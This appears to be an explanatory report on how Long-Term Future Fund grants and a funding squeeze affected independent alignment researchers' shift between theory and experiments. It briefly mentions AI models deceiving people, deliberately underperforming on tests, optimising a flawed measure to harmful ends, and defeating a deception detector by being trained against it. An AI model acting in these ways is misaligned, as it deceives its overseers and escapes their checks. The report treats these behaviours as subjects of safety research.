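| $5 million | A recent master's graduate works on safety evaluations with a senior researcher | $75,000 | Experimental |
| $7.5 million | A computer science PhD moves into agent foundations | $85,000 | Theoretical |
| $7.5 million | Researchers buy more human ratings for a comparison of ways to fine-tune language models | $11,000 | Experimental |

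The bar at the time, 2.9, fell between the $1 million and $5 million levels. The interpretability project (a study of what happens inside a trained network) would therefore have passed, and the safety evaluations project could have passed or failed. The agent foundations project would have failed, and would have passed only under the bar of 2.0 that the fund used before November 2022.

A preference for experiments may not fully explain this pattern. The fund had already paid for the agent foundations applicant to learn machine-learning safety, and that grant had produced no substantial results. Even a manager who loved agent foundations might have hesitated to pay $85,000 for the same person to try something different. The same budget level also includes an experimental project, the human ratings, which cost much less and still fell below the bar.

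The applicant also wanted to move in the opposite direction to the field, leaving machine learning, in which they had trained, for theory. A rejection would therefore have blocked a move away from prosaic work. The top-ranked project came from a person with a theoretical background who proposed to study existing systems. Both applicants are partly invented, but they illustrate how a researcher's training can differ from the work they propose.

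Zhang said a borderline application might clear the bar with more signs of dedication, a stronger track record or evidence of exceptional talent, and that he would mark an applicant down for deceitfulness or reckless behaviour. None of these criteria depends on whether the research is theoretical or experimental. However, he also said that applicants sometimes proposed projects that excited their mentors but not the fund's managers or advisers. In such cases, a manager's taste in research could matter.

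Managers openly disagreed about the value of whole fields. The top group includes $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks with a biosecurity organisation, but the fund noted that some managers and advisers would oppose any biosecurity grant if the fund had only $100,000 to spend. It reported no similar objection to theoretical alignment research.

The fund also asked applicants not to make their proposals resemble the projects near the top. It said this wouldn't improve their chances, because it cared about whether a project suited the person doing it, including how enthusiastic they were. The warning suggests the managers saw this as possible, but it doesn't show that many applicants did it. Six projects are far too few to estimate how often theory proposals failed. Scores were least precise far from the bar, and the descriptions leave out most of what the managers knew about each applicant.

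### Near misses in November 2023 and December 2024

By November 2023, donations had recovered enough for the fund to describe more precisely the proposals that had narrowly missed funding. It published ten fictional projects, each based on one to three real applications from roughly the previous three months. It had rejected those applications for lack of money and considered them some of the most promising it had recently turned down.

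Six proposals were technical. Three of these were experimental: a language model that could also play chess ($25,000), lie detectors for language models ($50,000) and a system that learns social norms ($7,000). A software engineer asked for $50,000 to move into AI safety, partly by running interpretability experiments on a Go-playing program.

The other two drew on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. One applicant asked for $100,000 to finish a PhD over 16 months. They planned to show that an AI system with only partial information may be unable to tell which of several goals its feedback represents, and to extend singular learning theory to systems that learn from rewards. The other asked for $130,000 for a year of independent research connecting the theory to the inductive biases of machine learning and developing formal accounts of corrigibility, a system's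 willingness to let people correct it. Both applicants also planned some interpretability work, so "theoretical" is the closest label for them, though an imperfect one.

These were the two longest and most expensive technical requests on the list. Together they came to $230,000, or 64 per cent of what the six technical applicants requested. A theorist who needs a year or more to make progress may therefore lose out to an experimenter who asks for four months, even if the fund rates both fields equally. The fund said it regularly offered people less than they requested, but that their other options often made a 20 per cent cut unattractive.

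It also told a commenter that projects just above the funding bar looked much like the rejected ones, with no sharp drop in quality between them. Theory projects may therefore also have been among those that narrowly won funding.

The December 2024 list from the Long-Term Future Fund has no clearly theoretical project. It describes nine applications from the previous six months that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, without marking which were which. Four were technical:

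- A $60,000 study of how language models represent past and future, which would help to build realistic examples of models that behave well only until circumstances change.
- A $65,000 benchmark for goal-directed behaviour, which would pay three people for three months each.
- A $6,000 weekend project to replace small components of a language model with readable Python programs.
- A $175,000 PhD on how to measure and monitor whether AI systems are predictable. This is the hardest to classify because it combines tests with a general framework.

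Chance could explain why none of the four projects was theoretical. If a third of borderline technical projects were theoretical, as in November 2023, a random selection of four would include none about 20 per cent of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). The fund didn't say that it chose either set at random. Theorists could also have disappeared from the borderline because they were passing easily, failing badly or no longer applying, so their absence doesn't show that they or the fund had given up on theory.

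One reader said they wished they knew which of the December projects had passed. That would have helped, though even verdicts on all four altered projects couldn't establish a preference. The fund has made many more real grants than that.

### What the fund paid for

The LTFF paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million from January 2022 to April 2023, about 40 per cent of the grants that EA Funds counts over the fund's lifetime. Fifty-two of the grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report on their grants. Of the grants that Bergal and colleagues list, 130 supported technical alignment research or training by individuals and small teams. The table divides these 130 grants at November 2022, when the fund raised its funding bar from 2.0 to 2.5.

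| Type of grant | January to October 2022 | November 2022 to April 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Experimental | 17 | 15 | 32 |
| Training | 26 | 16 | 42 |
| Unclear or mixed | 21 | 11 | 32 |
| Total | 74 | 56 | 130 |
| Theory as a share of theoretical and experimental grants | 37% | 48% | 43% |

The share of grants that went to theoretical work rose from 37 per cent after the fund became stricter. Had the share stayed the same, the second period would have included about 11 theoretical grants instead of 14, and a difference of three could easily be chance. Some grants were also too unclear to classify. If five of the 21 unclear grants in the first period were theoretical, that period's share would have been 47 per cent, about the same as in the second. The count therefore provides no evidence that theorists lost ground when the fund first became stricter,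 but it isn't precise enough to show that they gained any.

Another person might sort some of these grants differently. For example, three teams studied modularity, the tendency of networks to divide into parts with separate functions. A $125,000 grant to investigate how modularity arises in neural networks counts here as experimental, while a $72,560 grant to find formal definitions of it counts as theoretical, although Lucius Bushnaq worked on both. The third team's work also counts as theoretical, despite its computing budget, because the team approached modularity through selection theorems, which are results about the features that selection or training should produce in any successful agent.

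Theory received 41 per cent of the money for theoretical and experimental research in the first period and 39 per cent in the second. But the median theoretical grant fell from about $48,500 to $24,000, and the median experimental grant fell from $26,000 to $16,300. John Wentworth and David Udell each received a year of funding in autumn 2022. By early 2023, theorists more often received a few months of funding. Matt MacDermott, for example, received $24,000 for three months of agent foundations research.

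The later grants may have been smaller because more of the grantees were newcomers or asked for less, rather than because the fund had become less generous to theorists. Still, a theorist with three or four months of funding would soon have needed to apply again, and by then the fund was putting grants on hold.

The dates also give an early look at the effect of ChatGPT. The fund's median response time was 29 days, so most people who received a decision between January and April 2023 had probably applied around or after ChatGPT's release. The fund approved 11 theoretical and 11 experimental grants in those months. One gave Liam Carroll $8,000 to explain singular learning theory to computer scientists in a series of blog posts. Language models had not led most independents to abandon theory by the time they wrote these applications.

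Training grants may have influenced the later mix of topics more than research grants did. They were the largest group, and about ten of the 42 summaries mention machine learning, including online courses and engineering practice. Only one names a theoretical approach. Viktoria Malyasova received $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism, part of Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical programme, before starting at SERI MATS. Someone who has just spent six months practising on models will find it easier to propose an experiment next, although theorists need machine learning too and learning it doesn't commit anyone to experiments.

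Two of the five invented research projects among the November 2023 near misses were theoretical. That 40 per cent share is close to theory's 43 per cent of the research grants the fund had approved by April. If managers had been cutting theory first, it should have been more common among the near misses. The comparison does not suggest a bias against theory, but it is weak evidence because it uses five invented projects and covers different months.

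### Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner

Oliver Habryka's explanations of two grants show how a theorist or a researcher with unpopular ideas could pass.

He backed Kosoy's $100,000 grant largely on references, because he couldn't judge the mathematics himself. He also thought her comments in other discussions showed a deep understanding of alignment, and the fund had given her a similar amount in late 2020.

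He called the work "Deconfusion Research" because he expected it mainly to clear up mistaken assumptions. He added that he was deferring to others so heavily that he didn't particularly trust his own predictions about its effects. Mathematical work that almost nobody can assess is at a disadvantage with a committee, but in this case references overcame it.

Habryka had heard that an interview with Kosoy on the AI X-risk Research Podcast was an easier introduction, but it came out too late for his evaluation. The LTFF was helping to pay for the podcast, and in January 2023 it gave the host, Daniel Filan, $23,544 for twelve more episodes. It did so partly because Asya Bergal thought conversations could reveal the reasons for a piece of research, and how confident its authors were, better than papers do.

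In Turner's case, Habryka understood the research well enough to disagree with it. He had been unexcited by Turner's early work on power-seeking, which tried to prove when AI systems would seek control over their surroundings, and was not much more enthusiastic about shard theory. The fund had nevertheless paid Turner $30,000 in 2020 to study power-seeking, $30,000 in 2021 to define side effects formally and $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a research fellowship. In March 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team of five led by Turner for experiments with steering vectors, which change a network's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity.

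Habryka then supported another $220,000 for a year of research on shard theory and interpretability, which the LTFF had approved but not yet paid when it published its report. He thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner kept getting more interesting results than Habryka expected from approaches Habryka had considered unpromising. Habryka saw this as a reason to fund more of the work, because he thought it was more valuable to encourage research that showed he might be wrong than research whose effects he could already predict.

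He preferred some of Turner's projects to others. He thought steering vectors were an obvious thing to try, and he wanted many more people to work on that kind of idea. He thought the theorems about power-seeking were worth having, but he regretted their formal presentation, which had led people to read too much into them. He thought Turner regretted it too.

Turner moved from formal proofs towards experiments while the LTFF kept funding both, so a rejection by the fund can't explain the move, although a grantee might notice which results the managers liked best. Habryka wrote of the directions that Turner "keeps choosing", which suggests that Habryka saw the choices as Turner's own.

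In explaining the grant, Habryka also wrote that since FTX's collapse he had been considering whether the LTFF should pay people much less, and accept losing some of them, so that it could survive future shocks. He was still undecided. In the same report, Parikh wrote that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company, and that he expected lower grants to push some grantees into better-paid private jobs. Experimenters were probably more likely to have such offers, so the fund might have lost more experimenters than theorists if it had cut stipends instead of the number of grants.

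### Newcomers had less to rely on

Kosoy and Turner already had reputations. The fund gave grants to less established experimenters, which suggests that they had an advantage over unknown theorists.

The clearest example is Jessica Rumbelow, who received $195,000 in March 2023 to start an interpretability organisation called Leap Laboratories. During SERI MATS, she and Matthew Watkins had discovered anomalous tokens, fragments of text such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that made language models behave strangely. Matthew Gray, who evaluated the application, was excited mainly by the strength of that work. He thought it illustrated a general benefit of interpretability, that other people can easily check and repeat the results. Anyone with access to the model could test the tokens by typing them in, whereas Kosoy's mathematics took longer to check.

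But proposing experiments wasn't always enough to persuade evaluators. Thomas Larsen evaluated a proposal from a team of four who wanted $167,480 to extend a method for finding what a language model internally represents as true. He asked whether success would help with alignment and how likely the team was to succeed. He expected the method to improve monitoring slightly without solving the underlying problem. Developers could use it to spot a deceptive system, but if they then trained the system against the detector, he expected the detector to stop working. He found the team's ideas reasonable but not amazing, and none of its members had an established research record.

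The team got the money. Strong references from Wentworth and from Collin Burns, lead author of the original method, made Larsen much more excited about the proposal. Habryka had doubted a theoretical direction but supported it because of the researcher, and Larsen did much the same for an experimental one. In both cases, being known to the right people mattered more than agreeing with the evaluator about the best route to alignment.

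The LTFF also took chances on theorists who asked for small grants. It gave Iván Godoy $6,000 for six months of study and research, tentatively on agent foundations, and Johannes Mayer $24,000 to turn intuitive ideas such as goals and wanting into concepts that apply to computational systems. So some theorists who weren't well known could pass the bar of 2.5, but it is unknown whether similar applicants could pass at 2.9.

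### Did the fund push researchers, or had they already moved?

As money ran out, small grantmakers could have pushed independent researchers towards prosaic work by rejecting more theorists, or by leading theorists to expect rejection and change their proposals before applying. Alternatively, applicants may have already lost interest in theory for other reasons, and grantmakers approved a fairly representative selection of the proposals they received.

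A list of successful applications doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose 40 theorists and 60 experimenters apply, and half of each group succeeds, so the fund makes 20 theoretical and 30 experimental grants. The next year, the same numbers apply, but the fund is biased against theorists and accepts only a quarter of them, so it makes 10 theoretical and 30 experimental grants. An even-handed fund that still accepted half of each group would have made the same number of each kind of grant if only 20 theorists had applied.

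The rejection rate for each topic is missing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the LTFF accepted 159 of the 825 applications it decided between May 2023 and March 2024 and rejected the other 666, including 513 it had fully evaluated. The topics of those 513 applications would be better evidence of its preferences than all three fictionalised lists.

Even so, the evidence up to April 2023 counts against the stronger versions of both explanations, because the fund was still approving about as much theory as before. If it had started to reject theorists, more of them must have applied to keep the share steady. If many theorists had already changed their proposals, the fund must have favoured those who still proposed theory. Either is possible, but it is simpler to suppose that neither the fund nor the theorists had changed much.

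A push is more plausible after April 2023, when the bar peaked and language models kept improving, especially for newcomers who needed long grants and had no well-known referee. Some theorists on the November list were still asking for a year or more of funding, so not all of them had adapted to what they thought the fund wanted. There may have been fewer of them by December 2024, but four projects are poor evidence for that.

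Training programmes could also have affected which proposals the fund received. SERI MATS was a common route to an LTFF grant, and its early mentors included Wentworth as well as language model researchers. Seven of the research grants counted above went to former participants. Three were theoretical, three were experimental and one was unclear. Newcomers often continued projects they had begun with a mentor. If the programme had later recruited fewer theoretical mentors, the LTFF would therefore have received fewer theoretical proposals about a year later, whatever its own managers preferred.

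## What did independent researchers work on after the squeeze?

By 2025 most published alignment work was about existing models, but the best-known independent theorists were still doing theory. Some independents moved towards experiments while they still had grants, and others took jobs. None of the yearly surveys of the field counts independents separately, so most of the evidence comes from following the careers of named researchers, who are probably more successful than average.

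### Three surveys of the field

The surveys come from a team connected with Arb Research, a research consultancy. They divide technical AI safety into agendas, lines of research that several people or papers share. Most entries list a few names, recent papers, funders and a rough number of full-time researchers. The first edition was *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), followed by *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

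The compilers called their work shallow because they weren't specialists in most of the subjects. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, and used only public information. In 2023 they warned readers to expect more than ten inaccurate claims. They also said they didn't distinguish between large companies, individual researchers and loose networks of people with similar interests.

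Few agendas kept the same name and scope for all three years. The table gives the estimated number of full-time researchers for some that did.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Vanessa Kosoy) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth) | about 2 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Formal models of power-seeking and corrigibility | 3 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Activation engineering (steering a model by changing its internal activity) | about 20 | 10 or more | 20–100 |
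| Tests of what models can do | about 63 | 100 or more | 100 or more |

The first three agendas are theoretical and the last two are experimental. The theoretical groups were tiny throughout, and none clearly shrank. The experimental agendas grew, but the ranges are too wide to measure how fast.

The totals for theory have the same problem. The estimates in the 2023 theory section add up to about 70 full-time researchers, including 15 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, and 11 at the company Conjecture. In 2024 the compilers gave most agendas a range, such as 1–10 or 10–50. The fourteen theoretical entries add up to between 35 and 195 people, so theory could have halved or more than doubled. The compilers had also moved Conjecture's work and several plans for mathematically verified AI out of the theory section.

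Most of the field was already doing experiments in 2023. The first edition estimated that about 80 people were trying to reverse-engineer neural networks and 63 were testing what models could do. Together they were twice the size of the whole theory section, even without the roughly 1,000 people in industry who adjusted models' behaviour after their initial training. The compilers called this last kind of work "prosaic alignment" in 2023, but renamed it "iterative alignment" in 2024 because they thought a field's name should be one its own researchers would accept.

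Growth elsewhere could have made theory a smaller part of the field even if every theorist had carried on. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, a rise of about 26 per cent a year. Arb's compilers thought the field was growing by around 20 per cent a year. At 20 per cent, a group that stays at three people loses a sixth of its share of the field every year.

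The growth analysis is of little use for studying independents, because its author counted people at organisations he could find. One commenter thought he had missed dozens of organisations that did at least some safety work. A theorist working alone at home would probably not have been counted.

### What researchers published in 2025

The next table shows the number of papers and posts under each topic heading in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, excluding 54 that the survey lists under particular AI companies.

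| Heading | Papers and posts listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling models' behaviour from outside | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations, including deliberate attacks on models | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Several AI systems, or AI and society | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 13 | 2% |

The first three headings, which cover mostly experiments on existing models, account for 79 per cent of the list. Sparse coding alone, an interpretability method that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler pieces, has 44 entries. Agent foundations has ten, four of which Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote.

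These are shares of a reading list, so they don't show how many people worked on each topic. A blog post by one theorist counts the same as a paper by twenty employees, and some papers appear under several headings. The list isn't perfectly reliable either. Someone from the company AE Studio pointed out that the three papers listed for its agenda had invented titles, probably generated by a language model. The compilers had used language models to filter and sort links, and said people had checked the results.

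*Methodology*, which explains how the compilers made the 2025 edition, acknowledges another bias. They tried to include early work that was hard to describe, but mostly captured research that people can already write papers about, so the edition probably misses some independent theory. However, they went through every post on the AI Alignment Forum, where theorists without an employer often publish, so a theorist who posted regularly had a reasonable chance of inclusion.

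Publication counts from different years are not comparable. The number of links in the survey rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the field grew and partly because the compilers looked harder. For the 2025 edition they also searched an academic archive systematically for papers about "alignment", which would have found many university experiments that earlier editions missed.

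The problem a researcher studies also doesn't reveal their method. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the survey's website, counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address the difficulty of making a system accept correction. The 24 include both Kosoy's mathematics and activation engineering, so a researcher could switch from proofs to experiments and still appear to be working on the same problem.

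### Which agendas depended on small grants?

The 2023 edition comes closest to identifying independent researchers, because it often names both the researcher and the funder. Eight of its entries describe at most four people and list a private donor or a funder that gives to individuals. These eight are the nearest thing to a sample of independent research just after the worst of the squeeze.

| Agenda in 2023 | Researchers named | Money listed | Type | What the 2024 edition lists |
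|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Vanessa Kosoy | no total | Theory | three researchers |
| What optimisation is | Alex Altair, Jacob Hilton, Thomas Kwa | no total | Theory | other people; Altair has his own entry |
| Boundaries between an agent and its surroundings | Chris Lakin and two others | under $100,000 | Theory | the equivalent of half a job |
| Sudden jumps in AI capability | Hebbar, earlier with two others | $269,200 | Theory | no active entry |
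| Defining disempowerment | Damiano Fornasiere, Pietro Greiner | $60,300 | Theory | no active entry |
| Predictions that influence what they predict | Rubi Hudson | $33,200 | Theory | no active entry |
| Whether models learn to learn | Victor Levoso | $86,000 | Experiments | no active entry |
| Supervising AI systems that improve themselves | Quintin Pope and three others | about $100,000 | Experiments | mostly new people, funded by AI companies |

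Six of the eight were theoretical, nearly the reverse of the pattern in the whole field. This doesn't mean that three-quarters of independents were theorists, because the survey gave a theorist with an unusual idea a separate entry, while an independent who studied language models usually joined a crowded area such as interpretability, where it named only a few leading people. The compilers later described their early categories as more "charisma-based", meaning they had grouped work by who led it.

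Half of the theoretical entries (three of six) and half of the experimental ones (one of two) were no longer active a year later, but eight entries are too few to tell whether theorists dropped out faster. An entry might also have become inactive because its author had finished the project or published nothing that year.

Lakin kept doing conceptual work, though possibly for less money, but a change in categories can make a theorist like him seem to have stopped. In 2023 he worked full-time on boundaries, funded by a private donor and the Foresight Institute. The 2024 edition estimated that the whole topic had half a full-time researcher, and did not identify who was funding it. The 2025 edition has no entry for boundaries, but lists a new post by Lakin, *Alignment first, intelligence later*, under a heading about alignment beyond single AI systems.

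EA Funds was the most common funder of theoretical work in 2024, but not the only one. Six of the fourteen theoretical entries in the 2024 edition list EA Funds or the Long-Term Future Fund among their funders. The sums were small. The edition records publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024 of $123,000 for Kosoy's agenda and $60,000 for Altair's. The two agendas had an estimated five researchers between them, so this was about $37,000 per researcher. Redwood Research's agenda on AI control had $6.4 million for nine people, or about $710,000 each.

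This comparison exaggerates the difference in living standards. Redwood's money probably also paid for computers, offices and other projects, while the theorists had income that the compilers didn't find or couldn't quantify. But one small grant can fund a $60,000 agenda, so one small grantmaker's refusal can end it.

### Individual careers

Following people from one edition to the next gives more detail than the totals. The table combines the surveys with the grants described earlier.

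| Researcher | Earlier income | Later position | Earlier topic | Later topic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | MIRI and grants | other grants | mathematics of agents | the same | Stayed |
| John Wentworth | grants | grants | natural abstraction | the same | Stayed |
| Alex Altair | grants | small group on grants | optimisation | agent foundations | Stayed |
| Abram Demski | MIRI salary | sought grants | agent foundations | the same | Stayed in theory, lost a job |
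| Steven Byrnes | Astera Institute | Astera Institute | brain-like AI | the same | Stayed |
| Alexander Turner | grants and a fellowship | Google DeepMind | proofs about power-seeking | steering models | Switched, then took a job |
| Thomas Kwa | MIRI and a late grant | METR | optimisation | tests of AI agents | Took a job and switched |
| Joseph Bloom | grants | UK AI Security Institute | interpretability | interpretability | Took a job |
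| Walter Laurito | no funding in 2024 | no later record | interpretability | lie detection and evaluations | Changed topic within experiments |

None of these people clearly left the field for lack of money, partly because the table is based on a survey of 2025 research, which would miss anyone who stopped publishing in 2023.

### When MIRI closed its agent foundations team

MIRI was one of the few institutions that paid salaries for agent foundations research. It closed its team for this work in 2024 and concentrated on AI policy. The 2024 edition lists the team as inactive and notes that some members were continuing alignment research elsewhere.

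Demski, one of them, looked for grants after the closure and kept working on the same kind of problem. Arb Research's 2025 survey lists him under agent foundations and as the only researcher on "tiling agents", the study of how a system could modify itself without losing its goals. He published *Understanding Trust* and *Communication & Trust* that year. He also wrote about condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, whom the survey also lists under agent foundations.

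Demski lost an institutional job in theory and became independent, or close to it. This differs from the usual account of a funding squeeze, in which independents give up theory to find a job. If several MIRI researchers did the same as Demski, their employer's move away from theory would have made independents more theoretical as a group and institutions less so, without any researcher changing topic.

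Other institutions were also moving away from technical research. The 2024 compilers described a continuing "pivot" to governance, and noted that the careers charity 80,000 Hours had made governance research its top recommendation after four years of recommending technical safety. A theorist who gave up on agent foundations in 2024 could therefore have gone into policy rather than experimental research.

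### Theorists who kept their topic

Kosoy's funders changed more than her research did. In 2023 they included MIRI, the MATS training programme, Lightspeed Grants and Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds. By 2024 MIRI, MATS and Lightspeed were no longer listed, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund was. By 2025 Arb Research no longer listed EA Funds, but listed the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

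Over the same period, the estimated size of the group rose from two to three, and it continued to publish on infra-Bayesianism and learning theory. According to a footnote in the 2024 edition, ARIA supported the group indirectly by paying for Kosoy's work on guaranteed-safe AI, which tries to provide mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. She may therefore have adapted somewhat to funders, but by applying her mathematics to a nearby programme rather than by running experiments on language models.

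Few independent researchers had Kosoy's record and references. Her experience is good evidence that an established theorist could replace small grants after 2023, but not that a newcomer could.

Wentworth also stayed with his topic, natural abstraction, and the 2024 edition still lists EA Funds as the funder of that agenda. By then he was working with David Lorell, and in 2025 they published on natural latents, variables that stay the same when different systems divide up the world in different ways. The original plan combined theory with experiments to test whether many systems learn similar abstractions, and the three editions give no sign that he dropped either for the other.

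Altair expanded, which was riskier. In 2023 the survey listed him among people trying to define optimisation precisely, with support from the Long-Term Future Fund. By 2024 he had $60,000 from the fund and a small team, which he had begun to call Dovetail, according to his comments on the 2024 edition. He put its average size that year at two full-time researchers. He also asked the compilers not to claim that his work would solve most of the problems they had listed, because he hoped only to clarify them for other researchers. By 2025 Dovetail had run a fellowship, and the survey named four of his collaborators under agent foundations.

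A theorist could therefore fund a few more theory positions with a grant that would barely pay one engineer. Smaller grants elsewhere also helped some researchers continue their work. Thomas Larsen had used Manifund to support Thane Ruthenis's work on standalone world-models, and Ruthenis also appears in the 2025 list for agent foundations.

Tamsin Leake's plan to give an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics is, by contrast, the clearest case of a named theoretical agenda that shrank as its recorded funding fell. By 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund was supporting the plan, and the survey estimated $438,000 or more for about three people. The 2024 edition recorded only $55,000 in announced funding, from the same fund, and the 2025 edition doesn't include the plan among its active agendas. The two sums may cover different periods, and a research plan can fail for reasons other than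 money.

Byrnes is a useful comparison because his funding hardly changed. The Astera Institute supported his research in all three years, and throughout he studied how circuits in the human brain produce social and moral instincts, and whether developers could train an AI system to have something similar. His institute support makes him a borderline independent, and his case can't show how somebody reacts when a grant ends. But he saw the same language models as everyone else and didn't decide to spend his time experimenting on them.

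### From theory to experiments

Turner is the best example of an independent who changed methods before taking a job, although he held a research fellowship for part of that time. By March 2023 he had moved from proofs about power-seeking to experiments with steering vectors. The 2023 edition described the recent results from shard theory as "really solid empirical stuff", and the 2024 edition noted that the whole agenda had become more experimental.

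He had funding while this happened. The 2024 edition lists EA Funds, Manifund and Open Philanthropy (through MATS) as funders of shard theory and its descendants, with more than $581,000 announced over two years. By 2025, Arb Research listed him at Google DeepMind, where he worked on steering the company's Gemini models. His experiments probably made him easier to hire, but he had started them well before the survey listed him at DeepMind.

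A comment on the 2023 edition, probably by Thomas Kwa, shows the order of events even more clearly. The compilers had listed work on "catastrophic Goodhart", the danger that a system will do terrible things when it optimizes too hard for a slightly wrong measure of success. The commenter had found the problem while working for MIRI and cut his hours there to study it. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the work several months after he began.

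Kwa had therefore given up paid hours to work on a theoretical problem before he knew that anyone would fund it. A grantmaker's preferences can't have drawn him to the topic directly, although he may have hoped for a grant later. He then moved to experimental work as an employee. By 2025 he was the lead author of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take people. The surveys don't show whether he first decided to change his job or his topic.

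Matt MacDermott, who had an LTFF grant for agent foundations in early 2023, is harder to classify because he seems to have moved closer to current systems while continuing to do conceptual work. The survey's 2024 edition lists him in a group that uses causal models to understand agents, with support from EA Funds, Manifund and DeepMind. One of the group's papers that year was about measuring how strongly a system pursues goals. In 2025 he wrote a post about the difference between using a misalignment detector to check a model and using it in training, and the survey put the post under evaluations.

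Whole research programmes can make the same gradual move. Singular learning theory began as mathematics, but the research group Timaeus turned it into a way to study how structures form inside a model during training. Timaeus had about $145,000 from Manifund in 2023. The next edition listed $700,050 from Manifund, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Theorists who joined could apply their expertise to real networks, which is much easier than starting again in an unrelated part of machine learning.

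### Experimenters who took jobs

Several of the LTFF's experimental grantees soon joined institutions. Joseph Bloom, for example, continued to work on interpretability, but no longer independently. Thomas Larsen had doubted Bloom's chances of getting a safety job, but in 2025 Bloom was the first author of an update from the UK AI Security Institute on whether a model's internal activity can reveal that it is deliberately underperforming.

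By the end of 2023, Lucius Bushnaq, who had studied modularity on LTFF grants, was at Apollo Research. Apollo tests AI systems for deception and studies their internal workings. Jessica Rumbelow's Leap Laboratories had about five people and private investors by then. The 2024 edition also lists Open Philanthropy and EA Funds among Leap's funders and records $425,000 in funding.

These exits would have made the remaining independents more theoretical as a group, since Bloom, Bushnaq and Rumbelow would no longer count as independent, while Kosoy, Wentworth and Altair still would.

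New people kept replacing the experimenters who left. The 2023 compilers thought, with low confidence, that interpretability probably had enough researchers already, but they also called it an excellent way into the field because newcomers could prove themselves on projects that others had already planned. They praised MATS and noted that it was still short of money after a $185,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MATS also supported theory. It is listed among Kosoy's funders and helped fund the research that grew out of shard theory. The programme therefore didn't simply turn theorists into experimenters, though the number of ready-made projects favoured experiments.

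### Two cases without funding

People with no research income are the hardest group to find. The 2024 edition contains two cases, and they point in different directions.

Walter Laurito and three colleagues were working without a research grant, as volunteers or at their own expense. The survey estimated that together they did the work of three full-time researchers. They had previously studied how models represent concepts, but had moved towards work that developers could use immediately, such as detecting dishonesty and evaluating models. They wanted to show AI companies that such tests worked so that the companies would release tests of their own.

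The team was already doing experiments, so it didn't abandon theory for them. Its members may also have hoped for grants or jobs later. But their decision is at least consistent with researchers finding work on current models more useful, whatever funders thought.

The other case is a commenter who planned to build a general intelligence out of simple, readable code instead of a neural network. The commenter was working mainly on the foundations of game theory and said nobody was funding the project. Critics had told the commenter that attempts to write intelligence by hand had already failed once, and that conventional methods would almost certainly reach superintelligence first. The commenter hadn't changed direction, and was extremely pessimistic about how hard alignment would be. The compilers hadn't listed the project, and the commenter asked them to add it.

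Someone in that position has very little to lose by ignoring funders. Funders may also have refused to pay because they agreed with the critics, in which case the topic led to the lack of money and not the other way round. Two cases are too few to show which response was more common among unpaid researchers.

### The people the surveys missed

Researchers with public profiles are the most likely to have survived a squeeze, because they have references, readers who remember their earlier work and several possible funders. Of the theorists among the LTFF grantees described earlier, the active entries in the 2024 edition name Kosoy, Wentworth, Leake and MacDermott, but not David Udell, Liam Carroll, Iván Godoy or Johannes Mayer.

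These four may have taken ordinary jobs, started degrees, moved to experiments or continued their research without the compilers noticing. The compilers warn that an omission isn't strong evidence about a researcher's relevance. Even Byrnes was missing from the 2024 edition until he mentioned it in a comment and the team restored his section.

This makes it impossible to estimate from the surveys how many people left the field. Independents who ran out of money have little reason to publish an explanation, and doing so might put off a future employer. The table of careers lists four people who took or lost a job and none who left the field, but some must have left.

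The 2025 edition also covers research only up to 30 November 2025, more than eight months before the LTFF closed. EA Funds had supported nearly half of the theoretical agendas in the previous edition. Kosoy had already found other money by then, but Altair's only listed funder in 2024 was the LTFF, and researchers who relied on it as he did had the most reason to worry about who would replace it.

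## Were researchers following money, evidence or something else?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the theorist John Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers had chosen problems they could make progress on rather than those most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He disliked this pattern and called it "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth assumed it was happening and tried to explain why. Many readers disagreed, and their replies contain several rival explanations.

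### Does the field reward easy problems?

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. Alice learns how hard her problem is, correctly concludes that she has no way to make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If the same thing happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

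Nobody in this story is greedy or dishonest, and Wentworth accepts that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. Alice leaves technical alignment instead of becoming an experimenter, so Bob's kind of work gains a larger share of the field.

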